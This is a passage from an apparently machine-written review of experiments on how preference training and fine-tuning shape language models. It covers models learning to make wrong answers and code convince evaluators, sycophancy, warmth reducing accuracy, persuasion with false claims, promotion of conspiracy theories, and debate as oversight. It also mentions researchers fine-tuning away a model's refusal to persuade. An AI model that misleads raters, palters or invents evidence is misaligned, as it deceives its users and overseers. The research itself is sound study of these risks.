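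The model invented evidence both before and after training, but judges often found the earlier evidence nonsensical or irrelevant. Before training, it also contradicted itself, in one case defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, its arguments stuck to one side, and their mistakes about cause and effect were harder to spot. It sometimes quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, which could mislead even a judge who looked them up.

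The programs changed in a similar way. After training, they had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one case, both models wrote wrong programs. The trained model's passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, against 58.3% for the original model's, but it passed every test the judge wrote.

This fault differs from the one in Draft A. The judges accepted false premises because they lacked the time to check them. They had no reason to hold prior beliefs about a passage they had just been given, and the prompts did not state a user's opinion for the model to agree with. The experiment is good evidence that models can learn from training to exploit raters' limited attention, but it does not show whether they also learn to exploit raters' existing beliefs.

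It also isn't evidence that the model "knew" its answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activations. The method had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on their own trained model.

### A reward for being right

To test whether the imperfect reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded only correct answers. People then judged answers to 160 questions per task, chosen at random from the original 250. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Judges' acceptance of wrong answers increased far less than under the imperfect rewards, so reinforcement learning itself doesn't seem to have misled them.

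The programming result is the more informative half of this control because judges also became better calibrated about the trained model's code. In the reading task, the new reward depended only on which option the model picked, not its argument. The arguments stayed unconvincing, and judges often answered that they were unsure. This avoids misleading people, but a developer who wants persuasive writing would need a reward for good arguments, and nobody has one for arguments about the congestion charge.

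Two details make the original result harder to generalise. No rater chose between answers in the programming run, so it only simulated preference training. For the reading task, the paper's list of training data gives the model's input as the question and the two options, without the passage. Some of the model's arguments quote the passage, so it may have had access to it in some cases. If it usually didn't, inventing evidence was almost the only way to sound well supported. Models that can consult their sources might behave better under the same reward.

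### Agreement with users at each stage

Wen and colleagues compared two points in training, while Yang and colleagues tested the models that three developers released after each stage to find out when agreement with users first appears. Their three tests examined whether the models give in to pushback on mathematical and medical questions, side with a user's opinion when choosing between two positions, and protect the user's self-image when giving advice.

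| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Change at that stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | −5.4 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | +3.3 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | −5.8 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 0.0 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | +2.2 |
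| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | +7.2 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | −2.4 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | +4.0 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | −0.8 |

In every row, the fine-tuned model already had at least 92% of the preference-trained model's score. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The average change over all nine, including the decreases, is only 0.3 points.

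The 92% figure slightly overstates how close fine-tuned models come to preference-trained ones on the opinion test. A model that ignored the user would still agree about half the time, so the comparison should use only the agreement above 50%. By that measure, the fine-tuned Tülu 3 had 83% of the preference-trained version's excess. Preference training accounted for 7.2 of the 19.9 points that Tülu 3 gained after pre-training, or more than a third. That increase is not negligible, but it is the largest in the table.

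After preference training, OLMo 3's opinion score rose another 11.7 points during training with checkable rewards, which involved no rater choices. This increase was larger than those from fine-tuning and preference training combined.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that tracks agreement with the user, and scored training examples by how strongly they activate it. On average, preference examples scored about the same as fine-tuning examples in two of the three model families, and somewhat higher in OLMo 3. But the developers used between 7 and 43 times as many examples for fine-tuning as for preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all fine-tuning datasets. They conclude that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy from fine-tuning data.

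However, comparing averages is a poor guide to what preference training does, because DPO depends on the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer. Yang and colleagues report that chosen answers scored higher than rejected answers in all three families. The pairs therefore do seem to push models toward agreement, even though the test score did not rise in five of the nine comparisons.

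### Three objections to clearing preference training of blame

The models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters because few developers release a model from every stage of training. Preference training could have a weaker effect on larger models if they are more confident of their facts, since the covariance formula implies that a tilted reward would then have less to amplify. The effect could also be stronger, because larger models might be better at finding whatever the reward favours. SmolLM3 already scored 91.8% on the opinion test before preference training, which left little room for an increase.

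OLMo 3 is the only family whose score rose on all three tests at the preference stage, but nearly all of its preference pairs were rated by an AI or not rated at all. The increases are therefore poor evidence for or against an effect of human raters. Testing how human choices affect a model would require repeating the comparison with pairs that people had judged.

The most serious objection is that preference training may have influenced the earlier fine-tuning stage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that preference-trained frontier models wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning data. If GPT-4 learned to agree from its raters, and a small model then learned from GPT-4's answers, the agreement would appear in the stage-by-stage test as an effect of fine-tuning.

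As a first check, Yang and colleagues scored the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which scored lower than both the fine-tuning data and the preference data. This doesn't settle the matter, because the dataset reflects what some people preferred, not what preference-trained models passed on. A better test would fine-tune two copies of a base model on answers to the same requests, one on answers written by people and the other on answers written by a preference-trained model, and compare the two copies before any preference training.

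Whatever the original cause, a developer who cleans up only the preference pairs will start preference training with a model that already agrees too much.

### Training for warmth

Fine-tuning can produce this kind of agreement without raters. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) collected 1,617 real conversations with language models and had the models' replies rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, on the rewritten conversations, then asked the models factual and medical questions.

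Warm models gave wrong answers an average of 7.43 percentage points more often than the original models, which is less than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. Since the gap was already 6.8 points on the plain questions in that comparison, more than half of it did not come from deferring to a user's stated view.

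The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the published version, includes an example about whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models confirm that it doesn't, but a warm model called coughing an interesting response and then described it as fascinating. A rater who liked the friendly tone might not notice the missing correction.

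Ibrahim and colleagues used good controls. They retrained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', and were consistently lower than the warm models'. The warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect on errors only to 6.99 points.

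This experiment didn't involve preference training, because no rater chose the warm answers over others. But it suggests that preference training could cause errors indirectly. If raters reward warmth for its own sake, as the written criteria for supportiveness did in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the model may make more errors even if no rater ever favours a false claim.

### Attitude change

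In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether texts changed people's opinions on public questions. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts from one of five sources. For each of ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico and whether to keep the penny, participants rated their agreement with a statement, read a text arguing for it, and rated their agreement again.

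| Source of the text | Participants | Mean change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral sentence | 156 | 0.056 |
| Model fine-tuned on conspiracy websites | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same model, then fine-tuned on persuasive arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same model, then preference-trained | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments raised the change from 0.103 to 0.178, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference training added almost nothing (0.03 standard deviations).

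Dalmiere and colleagues built their preference pairs from an Anthropic dataset that records readers' agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument. They paired arguments for the same claim and marked as the winner the one that had shifted its reader's agreement more. These labels are unusually good because they are based on measured persuasion, while ordinary preference data contain only a rater's opinion of which argument is better.

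Preference training may have changed the model little, for several reasons. The model had already trained on the same corpus for ten passes, so the preference pairs contained little new material. Dalmiere and colleagues kept only pairs whose ratings differed by more than two points. They don't say how many remained, but the set was probably small. They also used a learning rate between ten and a thousand times lower than those they tried for persuasive fine-tuning. Low rates are usual in preference training, but with few examples they can leave a model nearly unchanged.

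The experiment can't rule out a useful effect of preference training either. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations. At the upper end, preference training would have added nearly as much as persuasive fine-tuning did. Dalmiere and colleagues caution that a non-significant difference doesn't show that two conditions are equivalent.

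The team started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that someone had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. An ordinary assistant might gain more or less from persuasive fine-tuning than this model did.

GPT-4 received a persuasive prompt and each participant's profile, but its arguments moved people no more than a single neutral sentence did, which is inconsistent with earlier studies of GPT-4. In a supplementary analysis, the preference-trained model was 0.12 below the fine-tuned one for people with typical initial attitudes, although the two group averages are nearly the same. The study was also not preregistered. The null result for preference training is therefore best treated as provisional, especially since large studies of political persuasion have found gains from training that selects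 for persuasive answers.

Dalmiere and colleagues didn't check whether the arguments were accurate, so the extra persuasiveness could have come from better evidence, invented evidence, or something else.

### Success with an audience and false claims

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured success and false claims in the same models. They had two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, write sales pitches from descriptions of real products, campaign statements from biographies of political candidates, and social media posts from news articles. The models were instructed to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or article, GPT-4o-mini used short biographies to simulate 20 people, who each read two versions of the text and chose one.

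El and Zou then trained each model on the version that most of the audience preferred. This counts as preference training with AI raters, although it uses neither a reward model nor DPO. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict what each simulated person had thought of the two versions. To detect false claims, they asked GPT-4o to compare each message with its source. These are the results for the second method, on 1,024 new items per task:

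| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | Messages with false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

False claims rose in five of the six cases and fell in one, and the simpler method gave the same pattern. The abstract reports these changes as relative increases, which makes them seem larger. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from about 23 pitches to 27, and the abstract pairs it with a gain in sales that came from the other training method.

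The sales figures are too small to be strong evidence. When El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times on the untrained Llama model's pitches, it flagged between 1.76% and 2.54% of them, a wider spread than the change attributed to training. Qwen's false claims rose even though its success hardly changed. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation is much larger than this kind of variation between runs. Populist rhetoric also clearly increased in both models, for instance from 26.7% to 29.9% of Qwen's campaign statements, but populist statements aren't necessarily false.

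The individual errors are mundane. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed a death toll from 78 to 80. The simulated audience saw only the two messages, so it could not penalise either mistake. El and Zou suggest that real users might use outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which would weaken the effect.

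The researchers also tested one model on one task with human participants. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% with the AI-simulated audience. The advantage with AI raters therefore carried over to human readers in this case. But participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and the researchers did not measure actual purchases.

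When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles listing only age, sex, education, income and place of residence, models still became more successful. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections still increased on average, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou suggest that disinformation may be tuned to people's worldviews and experiences, which only the biographies conveyed.

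If that is right, it would resemble the pattern in Draft A, where a model learns false premises that suit its raters' beliefs. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, because the two audiences differ in many ways and El and Zou didn't match the false claims to anyone's views. They could test it with the same setup by training one copy of a model on an audience that blames commuters for traffic and another on an audience that blames local drivers. An official who had expressed no opinion would then ask both copies to argue for the congestion charge. If each copy favoured its own audience's premise, training would have passed on the raters' beliefs.

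### Which results conflict

The experiments measured four outcomes, and several apparent disagreements between them disappear once the outcomes are separated.

| Outcome | Experiment | Training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator error | Wen and colleagues | RLHF | Up by 7 to 16 points |
| Agreement with users | Yang and colleagues | Preference stage | From −5.8 to +7.2 points |
| Agreement with users | Ibrahim and colleagues | Fine-tuning for warmth, no raters | 11 points more errors when users state false beliefs |
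| Attitude change | Dalmiere and colleagues | Preference training after persuasive fine-tuning | $d = 0.03$ |
| False claims | El and Zou | Choices of a simulated audience | From −2.3 to +3.1 points |

Wen and colleagues argue that RLHF leads models to mislead people, while Yang and colleagues advise against blaming preferences for sycophancy. Both can be right, because a model may argue more convincingly for wrong answers after preference training without giving in to objections more often. A developer who tested only for agreement with users would miss the change that Wen and colleagues found.

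El and Zou disagree more substantially with Dalmiere and colleagues. Both teams trained models on arguments that had won over an audience, but only one found a gain. The difference may come partly from what they measured, because choosing the better of two sales pitches is easier for a reader than changing their mind about the Supreme Court. It may also come partly from the training, since El and Zou's models learned from fresh comparisons between their own messages, while Dalmiere and colleagues reused a fixed set of arguments the model had already seen. Running both kinds of training on the same model and measuring attitudes afterwards would show whether the measure or the training matters.

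The results conflict most clearly where different models took the same test. Preference training made OLMo 3 give in to objections more often and Tülu 3 less often. Training on a simulated audience nearly tripled Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media but cut Llama's by more than a quarter. Even within Tülu 3, the preference stage that made the model give in less often also made it agree more with users' opinions, and Zahraei and colleagues found that its bias as a judge of arguments widened at the same stage. Shapira and colleagues' analysis allows for such reversals, because the direction of change depends on which of a model's own answers the reward scores highest. A developer therefore can't infer the effect on one model from the effect on another alone, and would need to measure the reward or the result.

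## Persuasion experiments: whether convincing arguments are accurate

Wen and colleagues showed that a small model could learn to make wrong answers look right, but they didn't measure whether its arguments changed anyone's opinions. Other researchers have had models argue with thousands of people about politics and conspiracy theories, measured how much people's opinions changed, and fact-checked the models' claims.

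*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation in which the model argued for a fixed position. The conversations covered 707 positions and lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

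GPT-4o then picked out 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the scores for 198 messages with those of two professional fact-checkers and found a correlation of 0.84. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence of how reliable the scores are for other models' messages.

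### Selecting the most persuasive reply

The researchers tried two ways of training for persuasion. In the first, they fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, to imitate about 9,000 conversations that had shifted opinions substantially. In the second, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 other conversations as a reward model, which predicted from a partial conversation how far the participant's opinion would shift. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies (20 in the last study), and the participant saw only the one with the largest predicted shift.

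This is best-of-N with a reward model trained on measured persuasion instead of raters' choices. The selection happened during the conversation, so the persuading model didn't change.

Selection raised the average effect of the two open models by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The paper's reported gain of up to 51% apparently refers to the 8B model, whose effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, at least as high as that of the much larger GPT-4o released in August 2024. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points, from a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write much the same reply each time, so the reward model has little to choose between. This is consistent with the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, since selection can't increase a feature that all the drafts share.

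Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Dalmiere and colleagues found the reverse, with nearly all the gain coming from fine-tuning. The results may differ because their preference stage reused a fixed set of arguments, while this reward model could pick among new replies to what the participant had just said.

Instructions affected persuasiveness about as much as selection did. Each conversation used one of eight prompts, including a bare request to be as persuasive as possible and instructions to tell stories or to appeal to social norms. The most persuasive prompt, an instruction to present facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.60 points, 27% more than the bare request's 8.34. The moral reframing prompt was significantly less persuasive than the bare request.

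The results for personalisation are the most relevant to arguments from premises the audience already accepts. Some models received the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In other versions, the fine-tuning data or the reward model's input also included details such as age, education and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. Giving a model the participant's views beforehand therefore made it barely more persuasive. This probably understates the value of knowing an audience, because people reveal their views over seven turns anyway. An official who sends the same leaflet to every shopkeeper gets no such feedback, so correctly guessing the shopkeepers' beliefs could help more.

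### Information density in models and people

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the difference in persuasion between conditions to information density, the number of checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. Density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and for 75% among the commercial models.

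The same pattern appears when people do the persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose which policies everyone would argue about, and the researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours. The effects below are in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about a neutral topic.

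| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 crowdworkers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

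The AI lost its entire lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited its messages to about 55 words and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. Without these restrictions, it wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second. The restrictions also reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Because length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. But the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words was, and it also predicted which groups of humans were more persuasive.

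AI was also better than human persuaders at getting people to donate money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. Neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later. Effects on political opinion also faded after five to ten months, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for the human persuaders.

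*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two surveys with 19,145 participants. The topics were the minimum wage and university fees for illegal immigrants in the United States. On the immigration issue, the models in the first survey increased support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok 4 was the least.

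Chen, Kalla and Le used the same information prompt as the *Science* study, and on average it didn't make the models more persuasive. In the second survey, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. An AI rater also scored each conversation for ten persuasive strategies. The prominence of sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change, while calls to action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest. The researchers acknowledge that attitude change may cause the calls to action, because a model can suggest a petition once the person already agrees.

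The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because one scored how prominent the evidence was and the other counted claims. Still, more facts may not make every model more persuasive. The main results of Chen, Kalla and Le rank the models only by persuasion, so they can't show whether Claude's arguments were more or less accurate than Grok's.

### Accuracy as persuasion rises

Most of what the models in the *Science* study told people was accurate. The fact-checking model rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the share dropped in conditions that increased persuasion:

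| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model selection, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the two versions of GPT-4o, so outsiders can't tell which change made the later one more persuasive and less accurate. The information prompt also lowered accuracy. With it, 62% of the later version's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. Newer and larger models weren't reliably more truthful. In one study, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which was over two years older.

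To estimate what someone could achieve by combining all these methods, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The language models made an average of 22.5 claims in each of these conversations, and 30.0% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions.

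Multiplying the percentages by the number of claims shows that a person in one of the most persuasive conversations read nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, and about sixteen accurate claims instead of about five. If the association of 0.30 points per claim found across prompts also holds here, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points of persuasion.

### Whether false claims do the persuading

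The fall in accuracy could mean that false claims persuade people better than true ones. It could also be a side effect of making so many claims, because a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes will run short of facts it can state accurately.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether inaccuracy itself makes arguments more persuasive by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 percentage points higher than with the ordinary information prompt, and its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that inaccuracy is a side effect of persuasiveness rather than a cause, but the test was weak because the prompt added only about one inaccurate claim in every 40. So small a change would be unlikely to make a measurable difference to persuasion.

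They also fitted an equation of this form to the averages for all the conditions:

$$\text{attitude change} = a + b \times \text{total claims} + c \times \text{inaccurate claims}$$

The coefficient $c$ was not significantly above zero in any of the studies. False claims could still persuade people, because an inaccurate claim also counts toward the total number of claims, so adding one changes the prediction by $b + c$. If $c$ is zero, a false claim adds as much as a true one. A model would then gain nothing by replacing a true claim with a false one, but it would gain by adding a false claim once it had run out of true ones.

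The later study supports this reading. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. With only 13 averages, the gap between the two percentages isn't strong evidence by itself.

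After each conversation, participants rated whether their partner had lied or made things up. These ratings were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), and participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Participants therefore provided almost no check on accuracy. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so AI persuasion isn't inherently less truthful than human persuasion.

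A developer who rewards a model for persuasion can therefore expect it to make more claims, with little pressure from the audience to keep them true. How many are false will depend partly on how many true claims support the conclusion. There are plenty on both sides of a debate over a congestion charge, but far fewer for the view that the moon landings were faked.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

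*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. To take part, people had to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their confidence in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their confidence again. The researchers fact-checked the theories and judged 91% false and 2% true.

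The instructions allowed the models to invent evidence for either side in every experiment except the third. The last column covers the claims models made to support a theory.

| Model | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
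| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

In the first two experiments, the models were not detectably more persuasive on average when they argued for the truth. Arguing for the truth may have made the largest changes in belief more common. In the first experiment, 16% of participants who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

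The last three rows show no sign that a larger share of false claims made a model more persuasive. When promoting conspiracies, Claude made the smallest share of false claims but raised belief the most, while Gemini made the largest share and raised belief the least. However, three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the intervals around their effects overlap somewhat.

Participants in the first experiment liked the misleading AI better. They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the AI that argued against the theory, and said it told them more that they hadn't heard before. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after misleading conversations and by 0.37 after the others. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued for the theory was affirming their judgment. The two AIs changed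 beliefs by about the same amount, so a developer who used these ratings as a reward would have favoured the misleading AI for reasons other than its persuasiveness.

The second experiment gave similar ratings. However, when the researchers pooled all the conversations from the four experiments where the model had followed its instructions, participants rated the AI more highly when it argued against the theory. The paper's discussion relies on the earlier result, and the direction of the difference across models is unclear.

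### Telling a model to be accurate

The third experiment repeated the second, but with GPT-4o instructed to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories lost little or no persuasive effect, while its arguments for them lost about two-thirds of theirs. The share of false claims in its arguments for a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

Part of this happened because the model changed sides. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, often because the accurate facts led it to argue the opposite. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. The researchers label this experiment exploratory because they didn't register it separately, and its participants were on average about 11 years younger than those in the second. The comparison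 between the two experiments isn't randomised, but the advantage for the true side is clear within the third experiment.

GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without the instruction. It promoted the conspiracy in only 21.4% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to, and more often argued against it. False claims made up 3.6% of its total, and belief fell by an average of 14.0 points among people assigned to hear arguments for their theory. Developers can evidently build a model that resists this use, but the Claude, Gemini and Grok models in the same experiment mostly complied.

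Accurate claims could still mislead. In the second experiment, the standard model increased belief in conspiracies by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, almost the same as its overall average. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. Draft C, with its true but selective report on shop takings, is a mild example. A developer who rewarded only accuracy would not prevent paltering.

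### Corrections and sharing

After the misleading conversations, participants learned that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI, which had the transcript, rebutted the first AI's false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and again ended slightly below where it had started.

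Correction worked well here, but under favourable conditions. The rebuttal came immediately, addressed the exact claims the person had just read, and followed an admission that the first AI had probably misled them. Someone who hears a bad argument for a congestion charge rarely gets any of these.

In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory reduced the proportion who would share a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points and increased the proportion who would share a post opposing it by 22.2 points. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. The proportion who would share a supporting post hardly changed with Gemini and rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant.

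These three models shifted private belief about equally in both directions, so something else must explain the difference. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false could damage their reputation. The posts were hypothetical, for ethical reasons. If the result holds for real posts, a misleading argument may convince many people, but those people may spread it less than they would a correct one.

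### Debate and the accuracy of judges

The best evidence that training for persuasion can help people find the truth comes from debates. In a 2024 paper by Akbir Khan and colleagues, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, two copies of a model argued for different answers to a question about a long passage. The judge couldn't read the passage and had to rely on what the debaters wrote and quoted. A program compared each quotation with the passage and marked the ones that matched.

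AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive, partly by generating several arguments and keeping the one a model rated most likely to convince the judge. This selection didn't use the correct answers, yet judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. The debaters were models from 2023 and early 2024, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest, but the direction of the result still challenges any claim that greater persuasiveness generally leads judges away from the truth.

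The same optimisation can help a judge who hears both sides but do little for one who hears a single advocate, as an invented example shows. Suppose the case for a true answer scores 0.5 higher than the case for a false one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge who compares them picks the true one 62% of the time. Optimisation then adds 1.5 to the true case and 1.0 to the false one, because there is more good material to find for the true answer. The gap grows to 1.0, so the judge now picks the true one 73% of the time.

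Now suppose the judge hears only one advocate, who is assigned the true answer half the time, and accepts a case with score $s$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If the true case starts at 0.5 and the false one at 0, the judge accepts 62% of true cases and 50% of false ones, and is right 56% of the time. After the same optimisation, the scores are 2.0 and 1.0. The judge then accepts 88% of true cases but also 73% of false ones, so overall accuracy rises only to 57%. The false case benefits from its full gain because there is no opponent, whereas in a debate only the difference between the two sides' gains would matter.

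The example assumes that optimisation helps the true side more. If it helped the false side more, the gap would shrink and debate would make judges less accurate. Which happens has to be tested, and the results depend on the task. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that two-turn written debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. In a 2023 study with human debaters, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

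Zachary Kenton and colleagues used AI judges on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also from 2024. On every task, judges were more accurate after reading a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with answering alone, judges did better with debate when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed on tasks without this difference in information. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier work.

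Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael ran the experiment closest to preference training that year, training a model to win debates against copies of itself. AI judges became more accurate when judging the trained debaters. They found no such improvement when they trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, which fits the contrast in the invented example.

The most obvious difference between these debates and the conversations about politics and conspiracies is the opponent, who has a reason to point out a false claim as soon as it appears. Participants in the persuasion experiments heard only one side, and when Costello and colleagues later supplied a rebuttal, belief in the conspiracies dropped sharply.

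Most of the debate questions also had an answer that the researchers could verify, which let them measure the judge's accuracy. The true side of such a question usually has better evidence available. Whether a city should charge drivers has no verifiable answer, although related factual questions, such as who drives into the centre, do. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* extended the evidence to disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people held strong prior views, but these were still factual claims.

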